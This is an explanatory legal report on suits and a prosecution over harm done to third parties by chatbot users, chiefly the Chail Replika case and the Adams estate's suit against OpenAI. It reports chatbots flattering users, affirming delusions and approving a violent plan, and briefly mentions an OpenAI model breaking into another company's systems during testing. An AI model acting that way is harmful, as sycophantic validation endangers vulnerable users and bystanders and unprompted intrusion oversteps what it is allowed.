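# Lawsuits by people harmed through a chatbot user's actions

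## The kind of case and the question it raises

Since 2024, people hurt in connection with chatbots, and the families of people who died, have been suing the chatbots' makers. Most of these suits concern harm to the user. A smaller and newer group concerns people the user harmed, such as a mother killed by her son or a woman stalked by her former boyfriend.

Two suits against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, show the difference between harm to a user and harm to someone else. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old ChatGPT user from California who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family argued that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations or flagged them for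 a human reviewer, and did neither. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, sued in the same court. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and the estate's claim does not depend on anything Adams herself typed. The estate presented the suit as the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*.

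The same two deaths also led to a suit on behalf of the user, Soelberg. Emily Lyons, who administers his estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco that December. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause her case because the Adams case was already pending in state court. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. In passages quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. He took the same view of liability for failing to warn, which depends on what a company knew or should have known about a risk, because the risk to Soelberg may have differed from the risk to his mother.

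Seeborg decided only that both courts could proceed at once. But the two cases involved the same conversations and chatbot, and largely the same defendants and legal claims, and he found that having a different victim could change the answer.

The suits have much in common. In February 2026, the San Francisco County Superior Court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI for joint handling in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group included the Raine and Adams cases, although the plaintiffs in both of those cases objected. The lawyers who first asked for the grouping had described their eight cases as those of consumers injured or killed through use of ChatGPT, a description that fits Adam Raine but not Suzanne Adams.

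### Who counts as a third-party plaintiff

In this report, a third-party plaintiff is someone who sues over an injury done by a chatbot's user and whose claim does not rest on having used the chatbot. The term includes the estate of someone who died. A dead person's legal claims pass to whoever manages the estate, so the Adams case bears the name of her executor, First County Bank.

The harm has to result from something the user did, which excludes several other kinds of dispute. One is defamation by the chatbot itself. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely named him as a party to a lawsuit, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, as reported in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). His complaint was about the false statement itself. Copyright suits against AI companies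 are also excluded, because the publishers object to what the company did with their work.

AI systems that act without a user's prompting raise a different problem. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces a press account of an OpenAI model that, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No user had asked for the break-in, so the harm did not come through a user's actions.

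Some cases are borderline. The stalking victim, who sues as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT wrote pseudo-clinical reports calling her manipulative and dishonest, which resembles the Walters complaint. Her case belongs here because she alleges that her former boyfriend asked for the reports and used them to harass her. Sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are similar because the software produces the picture at the request of a user, who chooses the person shown.

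### Suits, prosecutions and what counts as proved

In a prosecution, the state seeks to punish someone it accuses of a crime and must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. A plaintiff in a civil suit accuses a defendant of a legal wrong and seeks money or a court order. The plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

One event can lead to both criminal and civil cases. After the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the state prosecuted the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, who pleaded not guilty. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people who died, brought a civil suit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). By then Florida's Attorney General had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. A state can also bring a civil suit. In June 2026 the Attorney General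 filed *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), a civil complaint against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

A civil suit can also go ahead where a prosecution has failed. James Gates, of North Carolina, says that his estranged wife poisoned him with ChatGPT's help. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in October 2025 and dropped the charge the following April for lack of evidence, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*. Gates sued OpenAI that November. His suit has a lower standard of proof and a different defendant, but he will presumably still have to show that the poisoning took place and that the chatbot had a part in it.

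A civil suit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff gives her version of events and lists her legal claims. No court has tested any of it at that stage. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a stalking victim's complaint by her lawyers at Edelson PC, claims personal knowledge only of Doe's own acts and experiences. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that she has reason to think it true but does not know it first-hand. According to a footnote, Doe has no direct access to her former boyfriend's chat logs. Her account draws on documents he sent her, his own descriptions of the chats, emails on which he copied her, and the changes she saw in him.

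Other plaintiffs have differed in how much of the chat history they could see. According to Fortune (2025), Adams's estate told the court that OpenAI had declined to supply the full chat history, and it quoted conversations that had appeared on social media. Gates says that he has read his wife's logs, according to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*. A line of chat quoted in a complaint may therefore come from a full record, from a selection the user chose to publish, or from the user's retelling.

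**The motion to dismiss.** The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes for the purpose of the motion that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff any legal claim. A ruling for either side therefore doesn't establish whether the alleged events happened.

In October 2026, OpenAI moved to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Judges rule on these motions claim by claim, so the result is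 often mixed. In a copyright case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, the judge dismissed two of the disputed claims and part of another, and let three go forward (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

A finding is a conclusion about the facts that a judge or jury reaches after weighing evidence, usually at trial. Many suits end before a court makes one. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. The court declined to dismiss her main claims in May 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. As Mondaq noted, the court never ruled on the merits, so it made no finding on whether the app caused the boy's death.

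In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Doe's alleged stalker locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Courts make temporary orders like this to keep a situation from changing while a case goes on, and they are not findings of liability either.

### What a plaintiff has to show

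Most of these plaintiffs claim negligence, which has four elements. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid injuring that person. It must have breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable company would have done. The breach must have caused the injury. Finally, there must be actual damage, such as a death, an illness or lost income.

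When someone has died, duty and causation are usually harder to establish than damage, especially if the victim was a third party rather than a user. OpenAI had a relationship with Adam Raine, who used its service, but not with Suzanne Adams. Courts are generally slow to hold one party responsible for protecting strangers from somebody else's crime.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. She must also show proximate cause, which means that the conduct was connected closely enough to the injury to make the defendant legally liable. In a third-party case, another person's voluntary act, often a crime, comes between the chatbot's output and the victim's injury, and the defence can argue that this act breaks the causal connection.

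Many plaintiffs also claim strict product liability. They must prove that the product was defective, for instance because its design made it unsafe (a design defect), and that the defect caused the injury, but they do not have to prove carelessness. If a court accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product, these claims fail, however dangerous the design was.

### Principals and faithful service

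The legal elements leave open a question about the chatbot's behaviour towards its user, and stating it precisely requires a few terms.

A principal is the person or organization an AI system acts for. The term comes from agency law, in which an agent, such as an estate agent or a lawyer, acts for a principal. In these cases the principal is usually the user.

In a single-principal failure, the system fails the one person it is meant to serve. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether chicken left out overnight is safe to cook. He clearly hopes for a yes, and the chatbot gives him one. He serves the chicken to a friend and both fall ill. The friend is a third party, but the chatbot failed the cook, and an honest answer would have protected them both.

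In a multi-principal failure, the system serves one person as asked, and the harm comes from giving too little weight to others. A landlord wants a tenant gone and asks for a letter that will frighten her into leaving. The chatbot writes a persuasive one, full of legal threats he has no power to carry out. She moves out and he is delighted. Better service to the landlord would only have produced a more frightening letter. (The name is slightly loose, since the tenant is nobody's principal. What matters is that more than one person's interests were at stake.)

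Both definitions rely on the idea of serving someone faithfully, which can mean two things. In the instruction sense, a system serves its user faithfully when it does what the user asks. For example, if a man wants a furious resignation letter at midnight, the chatbot writes it exactly as he dictates. In the welfare sense, a system serves its user faithfully when it does what is good for the user. If a student asks for a finished practice essay the night before an exam, the chatbot makes her outline it herself, because she will have to write the real one alone.

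The two senses can conflict in the same conversation. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened man that his family is spying on him may be giving him what he asked for while doing him serious harm.

These cases raise the question of whether chatbots served their users faithfully at other people's expense or failed their users as well. The answer affects how to fix the problem. If chatbots are serving users badly, looking after users properly would also protect bystanders. But if they are loyally serving people who mean harm, they have to give some weight to people who are not their users, even when that means refusing the user. A court can decide who pays without settling this, since a jury could find for Adams's estate without deciding whether ChatGPT had also wronged her son.

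### The cases

The table lists the cases by date, using the filing date for civil suits. The earliest entry is an English prosecution of the user, with no third-party plaintiff and no chatbot company as a defendant. It belongs with the others because the court heard evidence about what a chatbot had said to a man planning to kill someone else.

| Date | Injured party | User | Chatbot | Defendant | Proceeding and court |
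|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest December 2021, sentence October 2023 | Queen Elizabeth II, the intended target, who was unhurt | Jaswant Singh Chail | Replika | Chail | Prosecution, Central Criminal Court, London |
| 11 December 2025 | Suzanne Adams, who died | Stein-Erik Soelberg, her son | ChatGPT | OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft | Civil, San Francisco Superior Court |
| From January 2026 | People shown in sexualised images | Grok users | Grok | xAI | Civil suits, United States |
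| 9 April 2026 | Jane Doe, alleged stalking victim | Her former boyfriend | ChatGPT | OpenAI, Altman | Civil, San Francisco Superior Court |
| April 2026 | Children killed or wounded at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia; seven families sue | The shooter, who died | ChatGPT | OpenAI, Altman | Civil suits |
| 10 May 2026 | Tiru Chabba, who died at Florida State University (other victims also sue) | Phoenix Ikner, the accused | ChatGPT | OpenAI, Ikner | Civil, federal court, Northern District of Florida |
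| November 2026 | James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning | Cheryl Gates, his estranged wife | ChatGPT | OpenAI, Altman | Civil, San Francisco Superior Court |

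## The Windsor Castle intruder and his Replika companion

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, a nineteen-year-old former supermarket worker from near Southampton, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told the officer who stopped him that he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II, who was staying at the castle. Over the previous three weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in Replika, an app in which users design an artificial friend or partner and chat with it.

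Chail pleaded guilty, so there was no trial. The fullest public account of the case is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), which the judge delivered at the Central Criminal Court in London on 5 October 2023 after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence. The remarks contain findings of fact, unlike the complaints in the civil suits.

### A plan older than the app

Chail had visited Amritsar with his family in 2018 and was angry about the massacre of 1919, when British troops fired on a crowd there. He told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre and to give his life a purpose. That February, March and April he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces. He later accepted that he had made some of these applications to get close to the Royal Family. In his journal, he dated the idea to his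 schooldays, but he may have rewritten parts of the journal to fit a particular story.

In September he searched online for information about Christmas at Sandringham, another royal residence. He tried to get a firearm on the dark web, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days after that purchase and 23 days before his arrest.

On 21 December he filmed himself in a metal mask, announcing that he would assassinate the Queen. He called himself Darth Chailus, a Sith Lord, after the *Star Wars* villains. Two days later he took a train to Windsor. At 8.06 on Christmas morning, already inside the private grounds, he sent the video to his sister and about thirty other people, and he surrendered four minutes later.

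### What the companion told him

Hilliard reported only one exchange in which the companion backed the plan itself. On 22 December Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the companion reassured him that this would be all right. Chail booked his train ticket the same day, though Hilliard did not connect the two. Hilliard also described earlier messages from Chail, but did not give the replies. On 5 December Chail said that he was an assassin and asked if Sarai still loved him, and on 17 December he said he believed it was his purpose to assassinate the Queen.

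Those replies, the best-known lines in the case, come from press reports of the prosecution's evidence. RTÉ's *Man jailed for nine years for threatening to kill queen with crossbow* reports that the prosecutor, Alison Morgan KC, read several of them out in court. Sarai said it was "impressed" that Chail was an assassin and "absolutely" still loved him. It called his belief about his purpose "very wise" and said he could do it "even if she's at Windsor". The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* drew on messages that the prosecution had shared with journalists. In one of these, Chail asked why his purpose was wise, and the companion answered that it knew he was very well trained. In another exchange, reported in Lee's (2023) *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*, Chail asked whether he had to try, and the companion replied "you have to".

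None of these replies is in Hilliard's remarks. There is no obvious reason to doubt that the app produced them, since prosecutors took them from the chat record and none of the press reports mentions a dispute over the wording. But they are a small selection. According to BreakingNews.ie, Chail and the companion exchanged 5,280 messages, which would average about 230 a day from 2 to 24 December. The published lines can't show how often the companion encouraged him.

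The chatbot objected at least twice when Chail said that he would die. On 11 December, he told it that he would probably die achieving his purpose, and it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, when he said that he would die the next day, it told him that it would never let that happen, but it also agreed that they would be united in death.

Chail later credited the first of these exchanges with stopping him. In police interviews in February 2022, he said he had been hiding in what he considered the perfect position when he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. He decided he was not a killer, came out and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted this account, stating as fact in his conclusions that Chail remembered what Sarai had said and so abandoned the plan.

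The finding depends heavily on Chail's own word. He gave this explanation two months after the event and never testified in court. On the morning of the event, he twice told the officer that he was there to kill the Queen, and he then told a nurse in custody the same thing. He said much the same to hospital staff the next day. These statements fit poorly with his claim that he had just decided not to kill her, and Hilliard did not discuss the mismatch. Two facts support Chail's account. He dropped the crossbow as soon as the officer told him to, and he had been in the grounds for about two hours without anyone finding him.

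Chail was young and suicidal. Even by his account, the companion only told him to live, and he concluded from this that he shouldn't kill anyone. It didn't object to killing the Queen in any of the exchanges that Hilliard or the press reported.

The companion also tended to give Chail the answer he seemed to want. On 13 December he asked if he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said that it did not think so. On 18 December he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, and it agreed that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it said that their love was real. Valentina Pitardi, a researcher at the University of Surrey who has studied Replika, told the BBC that AI friends always agree with their users and so reinforce what the users are already thinking. A model's tendency to validate its user whatever the facts is called sycophancy. A chatbot that plays a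 devoted partner might well approve of a plan when the user wants approval and plead with him when he talks of dying, without detecting that the two replies conflict.

### The psychiatrists' disagreement

Before passing sentence, Hilliard had to decide what state of mind Chail had been in. The main dispute was over psychosis, a disorder in which a person loses contact with reality and has delusions or hallucinations. Three consultant psychiatrists gave evidence, including two who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital.

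| | Christian Brown | Jonathan Hafferty | Nigel Blackwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Treated Chail from November 2022 | Treated Chail from February to November 2022; instructed by the defence | Instructed by the prosecution; interviewed Chail for four hours in March 2023 |
| Psychosis | Yes, a first episode around the time of the offences | Yes, developing in the period before the offences | No |
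| Autism | Yes | Yes, but not severe | Some traits, not enough for a diagnosis |
| Depression | Mild to moderate | At least moderate | Depressive thoughts; any episode mild to moderate |

Brown put the most weight on the chatbot's influence. Chail had described seeing and hearing three male figures, whom he thought of as angels, since childhood. Brown told the court that a fourth, female figure took the form of the Replika avatar, according to *Moment police stop crossbow attacker who claimed he was told to kill* (Booth, 2023). Chail came to believe that the chatbot was a "conduit" to a spiritual Sarai, and he told Brown that being united with her after death had been quite a big motive. In Brown's view, Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him.

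Hafferty treated the relationship mainly as evidence of illness. Chail had reported for several months that Sarai was real and that he could see and hear her. Hafferty also noted that Replika offered erotic role play, and that the companion first raised the subject, a week after Chail joined. The prosecution replied that Chail had known throughout that he was using a chatbot and was testing what it could do. Hafferty did not accept that a rational person would use a chatbot this way, according to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*. He also doubted that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen, because he thought Chail expected to be killed first.

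Blackwood read the same messages and found very little sign of psychosis in them. He thought Chail was an isolated and naive young man who wanted notoriety and had carried out a careful plan. He believed the figures were imaginary friends whom Chail could summon at will and knew to be unreal. His written report said that Chail had been able to recognise that he was dealing with an AI, although BreakingNews.ie reported that in court he was "neutral" on whether Chail had realised Sarai was one. But he thought the app's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions.

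Brown and Blackwood disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot may have strengthened his resolve. Neither made a firmer claim, and it would have been hard to do so because Chail also experienced Sarai outside the app. He was still experiencing her in hospital in February 2022, and she disappeared only after he began antipsychotic medication in March. Some of the encouragement he felt may therefore have come from voices, which chat logs would not record.

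### The judge's findings and the sentence

Hilliard agreed with Brown and Hafferty that Chail was psychotic by 25 December, and he accepted that Chail was autistic. He could not say exactly when the psychosis began but thought it was no earlier than September. Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. Chail had sometimes tested whether Sarai was real, as in the exchange about programming, but he did not accept the results.

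Hilliard nevertheless found that Chail's responsibility was "still significant". Before he became psychotic, Chail had already thought of killing the Queen and had applied for jobs that would bring him closer to her. While ill, he could still plan, buy equipment and hide his intentions from his family.

The chatbot plays a limited part in these conclusions. Hilliard treated Chail's relationship with it as evidence that Chail had lost touch with reality, and he accepted that its words had led Chail to give up. He pointed to historical injustice and the Amritsar massacre as what had first prompted Chail, since Chail had consistently given that explanation. He set out Brown's and Blackwood's views on the chatbot's encouragement but neither adopted nor rejected their views. He did not need to examine how far the app had fed the delusion, a question central to the Adams estate's suit over Stein-Erik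 Soelberg.

Chail had pleaded guilty to three offences in February 2023. The most unusual was under section 2 of the Treason Act 1842, which covers attempts to injure or alarm the sovereign. Parliament passed the Act after two men had pointed pistols at Queen Victoria, so that lesser attacks on the monarch would not have to be charged as high treason, which carried the death penalty (Crown Prosecution Service, *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*). Prosecutors did not charge Chail with attempted murder, although the defence accepted that he had meant to kill.

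For each sentence, Hilliard started at or near the top of the range and made a small reduction for Chail's age, remorse and clean record. He then lowered the term further for mental disorder and took off a third for the guilty plea. Finally, he shortened two of the sentences to keep the total proportionate.

| Offence | Maximum | After age, remorse and clean record | After mental disorder | After guilty plea | Final sentence |
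|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign | 7 years | 80 months | 66 months | 44 months | 44 months |
| Having an offensive weapon | 4 years | 42 months | 35 months | 23 months | 16 months |
| Making threats to kill | 10 years | 96 months | 80 months | 53 months | 48 months |

The three sentences are consecutive and total nine years. An extended licence adds five years, during which Chail can be returned to custody if he breaks its conditions. The court reduced each sentence by about a sixth for mental disorder. It made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement, which could help Chail only as part of the evidence about his mental state.

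Brown had recommended a hospital order, under which Chail would have received treatment instead of a prison sentence. Hilliard thought Chail too culpable for that and also wanted to protect the public, so he imposed a prison sentence with a hospital direction under section 45A of the Mental Health Act 1983. Chail stays at Broadmoor until he has had the treatment he needs, then moves to prison. His time in hospital counts towards the sentence.

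### How well the usual summary fits

Most short accounts of the case say that a chatbot encouraged an assassination attempt. A typical example is the Associated Press report carried by Fortune, Melley (2023), *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*. The same claim appears in databases that researchers use to count harms from AI. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023), an entry that includes text marked as AI-generated, classes the chatbot as an indirect contributor. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 569* goes further and says the chatbot "urged" Chail.

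"Encouraged" is fair, because the companion praised Chail's plan, told him he could carry it out and reassured him about the timing. "Urged" is a stretch, because in the published exchanges Chail raises the idea and asks for approval. The best support for "urged" is the companion's "you have to", which was an answer to his own question. The wording in the headline on Booth's report was stronger still, with Chail claiming that his AI girlfriend told him to kill the Queen. Chail told Brown that the angels, Sarai among them, had encouraged him but never told him to do it.

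The summary is more misleading about the order of events. When Chail joined the app, he had already been planning for most of a year and had owned the crossbow for more than three weeks. Anyone who reads only that a chatbot encouraged the attempt could easily suppose that the idea came from the conversations. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, correctly describes Chail as making his attempt after several weeks with an "overly pliant" chatbot, but that description could give the same impression.

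The published messages show Sarai, the Replika companion, encouraging Chail, but the judge accepted that he gave up because he remembered something else it had said. The usual summary also leaves out this second part. *The AI Accomplice* (2023), a magazine essay in The Dial, argued that only Sarai could have stopped Chail, but egged him on instead.

Nobody had to decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the app. His preparations suggest that he probably would have. The best evidence against this is that he told Brown he wanted to be united with Sarai after death. He expected to die in the attempt, and the companion had agreed that they would be together. The companion may have made dying easier to accept, even though he already planned to kill.

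### Why the court did not judge Replika's maker

Replika belongs to the San Francisco company Luka. Prosecutors charged only Chail, and Luka appears to have faced no lawsuit or regulatory case over what he did. The company had not responded to the BBC's request for comment. The Dial reported that in April 2023, while Chail was awaiting sentence, Luka said in a blog post that it deleted or edited potentially harmful messages when it detected them.

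The Italian Data Protection Authority announced in *AI* (2025) that it had fined Luka €5 million over a separate matter. The fine was under appeal at the time. The grounds listed in the European Data Protection Board's notice, *AI*, all concern the handling of personal data.

Hilliard could sentence Chail without deciding whether Luka was also to blame. The guilty pleas had settled that Chail committed the offences. Hilliard still had to decide how culpable Chail was, how much harm he had caused or intended, and whether he should go to hospital or prison. The chatbot was relevant to Chail's culpability because it bore on his state of mind. Hilliard did not need to consider whether Luka should have designed the app differently, since a company's carelessness would not make Chail's intention to kill any less his own. Luka was also not a party to the case and had no opportunity to defend itself.

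A criminal case against Luka would have faced a different difficulty, because prosecutors would have had to prove the company's state of mind. Under English law, encouraging a crime is an offence only if the encourager intends to encourage it or believes that someone will commit it. A chatbot's reply to one user is weak evidence that Luka had that intent or belief.

A civil negligence claim would have required an injured claimant but not proof of intent. The Queen was unhurt. The people Hilliard found to have suffered were recipients of the video, including Chail's sister, who said it reminded her of a terrorist's video, and a friend who was terrified by it. He called their distress very serious, but English negligence law rarely compensates distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness.

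## The estate of Suzanne Adams against OpenAI

Suzanne Adams lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. In early August 2025 he killed her by beating and strangling her, then stabbed himself to death. According to his estate, Soelberg had been talking to ChatGPT for months and had spent hundreds of hours on it, whereas Chail had been talking to his Replika companion for only about three weeks when he went to Windsor.

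Sources give different dates for the deaths. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* gives 3 August and adds that police found the bodies two days later, after a neighbour asked for a welfare check. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) gives 5 August and cites the complaints. The later date is probably when police found the bodies.

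Most of what is public about Soelberg's earlier life comes from his estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman. Their *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* describes a "normal, even idyllic" life before 2018, with a wife, children and a career in technology. That year his mental health began to fail. He divorced, moved in with his mother and drank dangerously, and the firm also mentions suicidal behaviour. He had been unwell for about seven years when his long conversations with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, began in early 2025. Both estates acknowledge this history. Adams's calls him already mentally unstable when he encountered the chatbot, and his own describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe".

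### What the published videos show

Soelberg posted several hours of video on YouTube in which he scrolls through his chats. In the videos, ChatGPT assures him that he is sane, agrees that he is the target of a conspiracy and tells him that he has a divine mission, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). He and the chatbot also declared their love for each other. But the reporters found no specific conversation in the public chats about killing his mother or himself.

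The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT supported Soelberg's delusions, because they show its replies, but they are much weaker evidence about the violence. Soelberg chose what to film. He may well have picked messages that he thought proved him right, in which case the videos would leave out replies that disagreed with him. They would also leave out any chats about violence that he wanted to keep private.

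The lawyers for both estates claim more than the public chats show. Courthouse News reports that, according to the Adams complaint, Soelberg stabbed himself at the chatbot's urging, hoping to rejoin it in the afterlife. Hagens Berman says ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" him to kill his mother and then himself. If the firm means that ChatGPT told him to do so, the chats that were public when the suits began do not support the claim. The firm may mean only that ChatGPT persuaded him his mother was an enemy, and that he acted on that belief.

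### Who is suing whom

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed its complaint on 11 December 2025. The defendants are OpenAI and related companies, Sam Altman, OpenAI's business partner Microsoft, and twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. The bank alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections to GPT-4o, and that Microsoft approved the model's release in 2024 knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. According to Collins and colleagues, this was the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft and the first to connect a chatbot with a homicide.

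The bank claims that OpenAI is liable for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law. It also brings a wrongful-death claim, which compensates relatives for their own loss, and a survival action, which pursues the claims Adams could have brought had she lived. It asks for damages, including punitive damages, and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT.

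OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and described its work on recognising distress, but its first statement did not address the merits of the allegations.

### How the design is said to have turned him against his mother

California courts can find a design defective if the product is either less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, given what safer alternatives were feasible. The Adams estate argues that several features of GPT-4o combined to turn a paranoid man's fear toward the person he lived with.

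**Sycophancy.** The estate alleges that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o flattering and emotionally expressive. It also alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge false premises, and to continue conversations even when they involved self-harm or "imminent real-world harm". A chatbot following those instructions would accept and elaborate on whatever Soelberg believed.

According to the complaint, he was disturbed when the printer in his mother's home office blinked, and ChatGPT told him it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device that she was knowingly using against him. On another occasion he said that she and a friend had tried to poison him with psychedelic drugs through his car's vents. The estate says ChatGPT treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

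A chatbot that introduced Soelberg's mother as a suspect would be harder to defend than one that agreed with his suspicions of her. In the car episode, Soelberg accused her first and the chatbot enlarged on his accusation, which is sycophancy in the ordinary sense. In the printer episode, according to Courthouse News, he mentioned only the blinking light and the chatbot suggested the plot. Collins and colleagues, however, describe the printer suspicion too as something Soelberg believed and ChatGPT affirmed. Soelberg's estate alleges that the chatbot first confirmed his suspicions and soon began suggesting new ones. The messages just before the printer reply would probably settle who first raised the suspicion in that episode.

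ChatGPT's memory can carry details from one conversation into later ones, and Soelberg's estate alleges that this let the chatbot accumulate his ideas and build on them. A suspicion that it had endorsed one week could become background knowledge the next, instead of being left behind when a new chat began. A second odd incident involving his mother would then look like confirmation of the first.

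Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT helped Soelberg "decode" receipts, shipping delays and phone masts, found threats in the names printed on soda cans, and listed more than ten attempts on his life, praising him for surviving them. The estate's theory doesn't require any single reply to be very alarming, because the alleged harm comes from the accumulation of replies.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT also told Soelberg that it loved him and was his best friend, while identifying delivery drivers, shop workers, police officers and friends as agents working against him. The estate argues that he came to trust nobody except the chatbot. If Adams, the relative who lived with him, had told him that his fears were unfounded, she would then have sounded like another conspirator.

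The estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week, over its safety team's objections, to release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. The shortened testing could not by itself have turned Soelberg against his mother, so the estate has to argue that fuller testing would have exposed the danger and that OpenAI would then have changed the model or held it back.

That may be difficult to prove. The alleged harm developed over months with one unwell user, and longer testing might still have missed it. The killing also came more than a year after the model's release in May 2024, which weakens the link to that one week but also gave OpenAI time to notice and fix the problem. The estate does not have to prove carelessness for strict liability, so the testing allegation matters more to the negligence claim, to punitive damages and to the accusations against Altman and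 Microsoft.

**Missing safeguards.** The Adams estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg see a mental health professional and never declined to discuss his delusions. Soelberg's estate adds that OpenAI had built such safeguards for other topics. The Adams estate was working from the chats Soelberg had published, so "never" may not hold for the rest of his chats.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four days after the earlier of the two dates given for the deaths. Some of the changes were meant to reduce sycophancy, and the estate can use this to argue that a safer design was feasible. But some users complained that the new model had lost its personality, and Altman promised to restore part of it. A court weighing risks against benefits could consider these complaints as well as the safer design, because other customers wanted the agreeable manner that allegedly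 harmed Soelberg.

### When a bystander can recover

The leading California authority on bystanders is *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1969. A nearly new car swerved across the road, allegedly because of a faulty drive shaft, and hit another car. The driver sued the manufacturer, and so did plaintiffs from the other car, who had bought nothing from it. The court held that strict liability protects bystanders as well as buyers and users if injury to them is reasonably foreseeable. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection, because they usually have no chance to inspect the product or choose a reputable seller, as a buyer can.

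Adams's estate says she never used ChatGPT, did not know what it was telling her son and could not protect herself from it. These allegations fit the reasoning in *Elmore* well, and under that case the fact that she was not a user does not defeat her claim. But the rule applies only if ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

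The bigger difficulty is that Soelberg killed his mother deliberately, however deluded he was about her, whereas the collision in *Elmore* was an accident. An intervening crime generally breaks the causal connection only if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that kind of crime. The estate will therefore need to show that OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen violence against someone its chatbot had helped portray as an enemy.

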